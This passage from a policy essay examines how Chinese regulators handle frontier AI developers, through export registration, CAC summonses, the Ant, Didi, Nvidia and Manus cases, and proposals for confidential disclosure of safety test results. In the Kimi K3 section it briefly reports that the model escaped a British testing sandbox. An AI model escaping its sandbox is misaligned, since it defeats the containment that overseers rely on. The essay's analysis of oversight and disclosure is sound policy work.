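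The lack of a published rule had already affected companies that officials hadn't spoken to. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) quotes the founder of an AI start-up that sells to foreign businesses. The founder said that before the draft, smaller companies had to judge for themselves what was compliant, and many held back their overseas business to be safe. Informal pressure can therefore restrain such companies without making them any safer.

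### What registration told the public

The ministries imposed one duty without waiting for comments. From 16 October, companies had to register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, even if the deal was already under way. They had to decide for themselves whether their technology was on the list.

Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. In Stan's English translation, the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official approval, but the Chinese wording is more modest. According to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), the account wrote that they had gone through the registration procedure and completed open-source release and overseas licensing.

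The difference matters for safety because readers could take "approval" to mean that somebody had tested the models. The main items on the ministry's registration list are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. They do not include safety test results. Registration also did not open foreign markets to DeepSeek, since people abroad were already using its models, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out.

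MiniMax confirmed its own registration the next day in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that the registration covered several recent models and some that MiniMax expected to release. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the public had only a state-media account's word about that company.

### The consultation on AI companions

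The rules on human-like AI began more openly, because critics could criticize particular articles of the CAC's draft while it could still be changed.

In a commentary translated by ChinAI, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, expected AI companies to object collectively. One likely complaint was about Article 15, which would require providers to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations. Existing standards let companies use that data by default if users could find the opt-out within four clicks. Chen argued that good training data was already scarce, and many users would presumably refuse if asked directly.

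Ding also predicted that the CAC would weaken a requirement for training data to reflect "core socialist values" because it would be hard to enforce. Ding based this on how officials had softened earlier AI rules. For example, a draft security standard required developers to keep a blacklist of data sources, but later versions dropped the requirement.

Chen and Ding predicted objections, but neither documented what companies sent to the CAC. The final rules were narrower than the draft. Comparing the two texts shows where the CAC relented, but not who asked for each change or what reasons they gave.

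Outsiders can't make even that comparison with a summons. Suppose CAC officials ask a developer for a full set of biological weapons tests and, after some bargaining, accept a questionnaire. If the CAC then announces that the developer has "completed rectification", nobody outside the meeting will know that officials had asked for more. In the export dispute, the main companies gave their views before the public saw a draft, so outsiders can't tell what they persuaded the ministry to drop.

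### The case for keeping safety findings secret

Regulators have good reasons to keep some of this information private. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, publishing those flaws before anyone fixes them helps attackers. Publishing prompts that break a model's safeguards is dangerous for the same reason, particularly if the model's weights are already public. Someone could also learn from a detailed biology test which steps in making a pathogen are hardest.

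Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, suppliers of network products must report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and people who discover flaws generally may not publish them before a fix is available. Similar rules for AI models would give developers time to fix flaws before they are made public.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. Test logs can reveal how a model works. A developer may also stop looking for bad results if it expects officials to publish every one.

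These arguments support withholding details, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a test took place, who ran it or what the developer did afterwards. The published scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 showed readers roughly how serious the models' weaknesses were, but would be of little use to an attacker.

People outside the developer and the regulator need different amounts of information before they can trust a claim that a model is safe.

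| Who | What they need | What can stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | The kind of failure and how to check for it | The company's code and training methods |
| Foreign governments | The version tested, the severity, and whether people in their countries can obtain the model | Unrepaired flaws in Chinese systems |
| Outside researchers | The test method, the scores, and how hard testers tried to bypass the safeguards | Working attacks and biological protocols |
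| The public | Who tested the model, the broad result and what changed | Most technical details |

Foreign governments can test an open-weight model themselves, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. They can't test a model that a Chinese company uses only on its own servers, so they depend on what China tells them about it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China and the United States set up a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents in September 2026. An American official who received a warning through it would want to know what had happened and how the Chinese side had checked, and would learn neither from a statement that the company had completed rectification.

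### Disclosure to a technical body

A reasonable middle course is for developers to give their full test results to a technical body, which would check them in confidence and publish a short finding. The finding would name the model version and the dangers tested for, summarize the result, and state whether the developer had corrected any problems. The body could publish more once the developer had corrected them, or after a set period if the developer hadn't.

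The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is an obvious candidate to run the tests, given its earlier cyber tests. But it has government ties and runs the industry's safety pledge, so foreign governments might not trust its findings alone. A second laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests, and the testing body could invite foreign experts to examine its methods without showing them the dangerous material.

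The testing body should also be separate from any agency that might want to use the dangerous capabilities. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's requirement to report software flaws had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws. If developers thought that reporting a model's hacking skills would lead to a request for a private copy of the model, some would be less willing to report them, and other countries would have reason to see the testing body as a threat.

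When a developer releases a model, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the full test report, which is a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the report can recalculate the code, and if even one score has changed, the codes won't match. This stops the developer or the regulator from secretly rewriting the report after an accident, though it doesn't prove that the developer reported its results honestly in the first place.

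A written finding would also give a developer something specific to dispute. The developer could argue that the body had tested the wrong version, or that the model succeeded only because the testers had given it the answer, and ask for a second test within days. With a release on hold, a quick second test would probably be more useful to the developer than a court judgment six months later.

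## Whether enforcement follows risk or politics

A second test can settle a dispute about what a model can do, but it won't help a developer that officials dislike for another reason, such as a speech by its founder or a deal with an American buyer. Critics often call Chinese enforcement political, a word that covers at least three complaints, each of which needs its own evidence.

One complaint about enforcement is that its timing is unpredictable. To show this, a critic would have to find that officials tolerated a known problem for a long time and acted only when something else happened. Another complaint is that officials treat similar companies differently. Here a critic would need two companies with comparable conduct, only one of which faced enforcement, and no difference in risk that explains why. The most serious complaint is that officials use safety powers for other ends. The best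 evidence would be a demand that does nothing about the stated danger, or a case that officials drop once they get something unrelated.

A regulator can deserve one of these complaints without deserving the others. For example, if it chose which companies to inspect by lottery, its inspections would be unpredictable but fair, and they could still be about safety.

### Ant's listing

China's securities regulator cleared Ant Group's share sale, worth about $34 billion, on 21 October 2020. Three days later Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, criticised international banking rules at a finance conference in Shanghai and said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality. Regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

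The official reason for stopping Ant's share sale was that the regulatory environment had changed. On the day of the summons, the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans and funded about 2% of them. If the rule had covered all those loans, Ant would have had to fund 630 billion yuan of them instead of about 42 billion. Investors were about to buy shares in a company that might need far more capital than they expected, so there was a good case for stopping the sale.

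The political explanation is that Ma had insulted the regulators. The Wall Street Journal reported that his speech infuriated government leaders and that Xi Jinping personally decided to halt Ant's listing. The newspaper later reported another worry, that people from politically connected families held hidden stakes in the company.

Both accounts are probably partly right. Regulators had issued stricter rules for financial holding companies that September, before Ma spoke. But Ant's lending was no riskier on 3 November than it had been on 21 October, when officials approved the sale. Ma's speech therefore explains the timing better, though the lending explains why Ant's restructuring went on for years afterwards.

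### Didi's data

The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in its New York listing on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. The Wall Street Journal reported that, before the listing, the CAC had suggested that Didi postpone it and examine its network security, but that Didi didn't take the suggestion as an order.

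In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The CAC listed 16 violations, including the collection of nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones and 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data. It also said that Didi's data handling had created serious national security risks, but that it could not disclose them for national security reasons.

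The privacy violations look serious, and a fine was a reasonable response. The timing is harder to defend. The CAC dated the violations back to June 2015 but acted six years later, within days of a foreign listing that it had reportedly advised against. It also opened reviews of the recruitment service Boss Zhipin and the truck-booking company Full Truck Alliance, which had both listed in New York that same month. Many companies that had not listed abroad also held sensitive data, so the listings probably determined which companies the CAC reviewed first.

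One defence is that the foreign listing did change the risk. Chinese officials feared that American regulators could demand records from companies listed in New York. If they were right, Didi's data was at greater risk in July than in May, even though Didi handled it the same way. The undisclosed part of the case might support this, but outsiders cannot check.

Officials wrote the relevant rule after Didi had listed. From February 2022, any online platform holding personal information on more than a million users had to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. This gave later companies a clear instruction instead of the hint Didi had received. The first AI developer that officials punish over a dangerous model could also have had only a hint beforehand. Other developers would learn from Didi's case to treat a hint as an order, which makes informal pressure stronger but also makes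 vagueness by officials more harmful.

### The cycle in *High Wire*

Angela Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) describes the 2020–22 crackdown as part of a recurring cycle, which she explains with a "dynamic pyramid model" of hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Power is concentrated at the top, so agencies take their cue from the leadership. While leaders want growth, agencies go easy on companies. When leaders become alarmed, agencies compete to show that they are acting. Together they may do more damage than anyone intended, and the leaders then ease off.

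Fragmented authority makes the swings worse. Until 2018 three agencies shared responsibility for antitrust, and Zhang finds that rivalries continued inside the single regulator that replaced them. In The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she says lax regulation let the big platforms gain so much market power that changing the competitive landscape now will be extremely difficult. She sees a similar risk in the state's lenient approach to AI. Acting late would matter even more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

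Share prices give a rough measure of what the uncertainty cost. Alibaba's shares fell by about 13% in New York on 24 December 2020, when the market regulator announced its antitrust investigation. On the first trading day after the regulator fined the company in April 2021, they rose by more than 6% in Hong Kong, adding over $30 billion to its value, more than ten times the fine. Investors evidently cared more about the uncertainty than about the fine. Some of the rise may have had other causes, and a share price doesn't measure harm to the public.

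Zhang also argues that the crackdown shrank the private sector's role in the economy, expanded the state's, and steered investors from consumer internet companies towards the "hardcore technologies" China needs in order to overtake the United States. Investment did shift that way, but US export controls and Chinese subsidies were pushing money into chips in the same years. To isolate the crackdown's effect, a researcher would have to compare similar start-ups inside and outside the targeted industries.

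The government changed its tone in March 2022. A financial policy committee led by Vice Premier Liu He promised to finish the platforms' rectification as soon as possible, through "transparent" and "predictable" regulation. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares rose 22% that day, although the committee had also promised to help the property market and support overseas listings. The Star's *China’s cyber watchdog tries to assuage concerns of Internet firms* reported that in August, Niu Yibing of the CAC said the agency wanted an "affectionate" relationship with internet companies. By then, the investigation of Didi had forced it off the New York exchange.

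The state kept control over tech companies even as it became friendlier to them. Feng reported in *China to continue with its carrot and stick approach to Big Tech* that another CAC official, Wang Song, promised "development and regulation in parallel" and special action against any "outstanding chaos". In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A year later regulators were again summoning platforms over their promotions and their treatment of merchants.

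Zhang's model explains these changes fairly well in hindsight, but it doesn't predict when they will happen. A developer can't use it to work out whether officials will be strict when its next AI model is ready. Zhang's model also doesn't show whether AI will go through the same cycle, since the leadership regards AI as more important to national power than food delivery.

### Nvidia and the chip guidance

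The CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, but the timing casts some doubt on the security explanation. The United States had blocked H20 sales to China in April and announced in mid-July that it would allow them again. The summons came about two weeks later, just as Chinese companies could start buying the chip.

The US lawmakers' call for tracking functions did change the risk, but Chinese officials had other reasons to discourage sales. China wants its developers to use domestic chips, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said in July that Washington hoped to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found the remarks insulting.

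Informal guidance followed the summons. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips.

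Officials extended their guidance on the H20 to a second chip without publishing a finding about the first. If they had been worried only about a backdoor, they would probably have tested the H20, published or acted on the result, and judged other chips separately. Extending the guidance looks more like industrial policy. But the two aims overlap, because relying on a supplier that a rival government can cut off is a security problem even if the chips contain no backdoor.

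The guidance seems to have worked. Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that large Chinese orders for the H20 had not materialised, and cited geopolitics and growing competition in China. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so giving up a usable chip was a sacrifice. Their apparent compliance is better evidence than a signed pledge that informal pressure can make AI companies act against their commercial interests. The guidance was easier to enforce because officials could monitor chip purchases and offer domestic suppliers as a substitute, whereas a developer told to withhold a flagship model would have no substitute to sell.

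### Seven developers and Anthropic's report

The best-documented summons of frontier developers concerned data. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of distillation, meaning that they used its Claude models' answers to train their own. It also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been sending sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

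Within 12 days, the CAC had summoned all seven companies (Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime) and was investigating two of them, according to reporting by The Information that Stan (2026) recounts in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. Officials had questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot but had not decided on a penalty.

The choice of those two raises the question of unequal treatment. Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges with Claude:

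| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Under investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | About 79% | Not the focus |
| Moonshot | About 23 million | About 12% | Yes |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | About 6% | Yes |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | About 2% | Not the focus |
| Xiaomi | Just over 400,000 | About 0.2% | Not the focus |

The CAC was looking into leaked user data, which the number of exchanges doesn't measure. These figures therefore don't show that it spared Alibaba, which is far larger than the other two companies. A company could send Claude a hundred million questions written by its own software without exposing a single customer. Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, said the CAC concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. To show favouritism, a critic would need evidence that Alibaba had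 also passed on sensitive customer data and that officials knew.

The case supports some of the arguments for informal pressure. The CAC reached most of China's leading developers in under two weeks and acted on a foreign company's technical report. Rahmoune (2026) reports in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other AI companies then began their own audits. A summons over dangerous-capability tests might likewise prompt companies that officials had not called in to check their own records.

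The Kimi K3 case is less encouraging. No regulator is known to have summoned Moonshot in August, when news came out that its model had escaped a British sandbox. In September the CAC questioned the company over data that might have reached an American rival. The September summonses became known only through a leak, so an earlier one could have gone unreported. The law may also explain the difference, since the CAC has for years enforced laws on data leaving the country, while a sandbox escape does not clearly break any Chinese rule.

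### Manus and the limits on travel

Manus makes an AI agent. According to Fortune (2026), its Chinese founders moved its main office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced that it was buying the company and that Manus would shut down its operations in China. The price was more than $2 billion.

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, said officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reported that they could still travel inside the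 country and that Meta maintained the deal was lawful.

On 27 April the commission's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The official announcement, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), cites "laws and regulations" without naming any. Michigan Public (2026) noted that it was a single line and didn't mention Meta. Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026) reports that by August Manus was preparing to operate independently again and warning users that it would delete some data going back to late December.

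In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou (2026) says he thinks China's decision to block Meta's takeover of Manus was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in its AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021. Those rules cover foreign control of businesses in key technologies. They allow up to 105 business days for the three stages of review, with possible extensions, and let officials order a prohibited deal unwound. Zhou infers four likely motives: keeping advanced technology in China, protecting data, stopping companies from escaping Chinese rules by moving to Singapore, and denying an American competitor a strategic asset.

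None of the four is about what an AI agent might do if it went wrong. That doesn't make the decision an abuse, since the review rules exist to protect national security and key technologies. Zhou also points out that the United States reviews foreign takeovers with similarly broad discretion. The exit ban is harder to justify, because it put personal pressure on two founders before officials had decided on the deal.

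Travel limits have since spread. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint in May, said that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. Some engineers had previously only had to report their trips. In September the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, also citing Bloomberg, said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. It wasn't clear how many families this covered.

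A State Council regulation in force since 15 September gives officials a firmer legal basis for exit bans. People who break technology export rules and may endanger China's "industrial or technological security" can be barred from leaving the country. As with Didi, the written rule came after the best-known case. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the rules have a "wide remit" and that outsiders will learn their limits only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

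Travel limits might help frontier safety by protecting a model's weights from a thief or a defector, but DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights. Limiting their engineers' travel mainly keeps knowledge of how to train the next model in China, which helps the country compete but does little to prevent a biological attack. The limits may even hurt safety by making it harder for researchers to work with foreign specialists on tests for loss of control.

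### Power over developers, and what officials use it for

| Case | Danger that fits the action | Other aim that fits | What the danger alone doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2020 | Lending with little of its own capital | Disciplining a critic | Officials had approved the listing 13 days earlier |
| Didi, 2021 | Misuse and exposure of personal data | Punishing a listing against the CAC's wishes | The violations dated back to 2015 |
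| Nvidia, 2025 | Backdoors in chips | Building demand for Chinese chips | Guidance covered a second chip, with no published finding on the first |
| Seven AI developers, 2026 | User data reaching a foreign company | Keeping information from an American rival | Little; the investigation fits existing data law |
| Manus, 2026 | Loss of key technology and data | Keeping talent and companies in China | The exit ban before any decision |

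The complaint about timing is strongest for Ant and Didi. Evidence of unequal treatment is weak in every case, partly because outsiders rarely know enough to find two truly similar companies. Nvidia is the clearest case of safety powers being used for other ends, though it also involved a genuine security concern.

The AI cases show that officials have power over frontier developers. Officials got them to answer for their data, pass up foreign chips and accept limits on where their leading staff could go. They used that power for industrial and national security aims. No public case yet shows officials using it to stop a Chinese model because a test found the model dangerous.

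### Harshness and leniency

Punishing companies for reasons unrelated to risk can weaken safety even when every company fears punishment, because developers decide how careful to be based on how much care lowers their chance of being punished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frozen launch costs a developer 1 billion yuan. An aggressive regulator freezes launches by 30% of careless developers but, because of politics, also by 25% of careful ones. Being careful then lowers the expected loss by only 50 million yuan. Under a less aggressive regulator that freezes launches by 15% of careless developers and 1% of careful ones, it lowers the expected loss by 140 million. If proper testing costs 100 million, developers will pay for it only under the less aggressive regulator.

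Politically driven enforcement also makes it risky for companies to keep records. After Didi's listing, investigators went through years of its data practices and found 16 violations. An AI developer that expects similar treatment after an unrelated dispute might run fewer tests, discuss the results by phone, or give the worst ones vague names in its files. The regulator would then lose the test logs it needs to check safety claims. A rule barring officials from using voluntarily reported test results in other cases would help, but only if developers trusted officials to follow it.

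The opposite danger is that officials go easy on national champions. ChinaTechNews observes that developers around the world have been turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. An official who delayed a leading model would therefore be holding back one of China's most successful exports. The champions know this, and if they expect officials to find a reason to approve the model, they have less reason to look for dangers themselves.

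Being a national champion doesn't protect a company from all enforcement, since the CAC investigated DeepSeek over leaked data. The state can be strict about technology or information leaving China and still be lax about the release of a risky model. That combination would be bad for safety because developers would learn to hide their problems and continue releasing models.

### When leaders put safety first

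Discretion can also help safety. If agencies follow the leadership's priorities, as Zhang argues, then a leadership that cared enough about catastrophic risks could quickly direct the same enforcement tools at them. Officials could summon a developer's founders, forbid them to leave during an investigation, and block a release under a broadly worded security rule.

There are signs that China's leaders care about the risk of losing control of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control" and told the authorities to pay close attention to its risks, The Straits Times reported. An expert commentary on the CAC's website had already explained that the "preventing loss of control" principle in the AI Safety Governance Framework was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Chinese officials read such statements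 for guidance on what to prioritise, so the statements are more than propaganda for foreigners.

But the leadership has also told officials to win the technological competition with the United States, and Xi's remark leaves unclear which goal comes first when they conflict. When Anthropic called for slower AI development that September, the state-run Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. Superiors also lack a measure of "human control" for judging officials, whereas they could use air quality measurements before the Olympics.

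Leaders' priorities can also change. Less than 17 months after halting Ant's listing, the government was reassuring investors that the crackdown would soon end. A developer could release several generations of models in that time. If leaders put catastrophic risk first for a year and then began to worry about growth again, a safety regime that depended on their attention would weaken just as the models became more dangerous.
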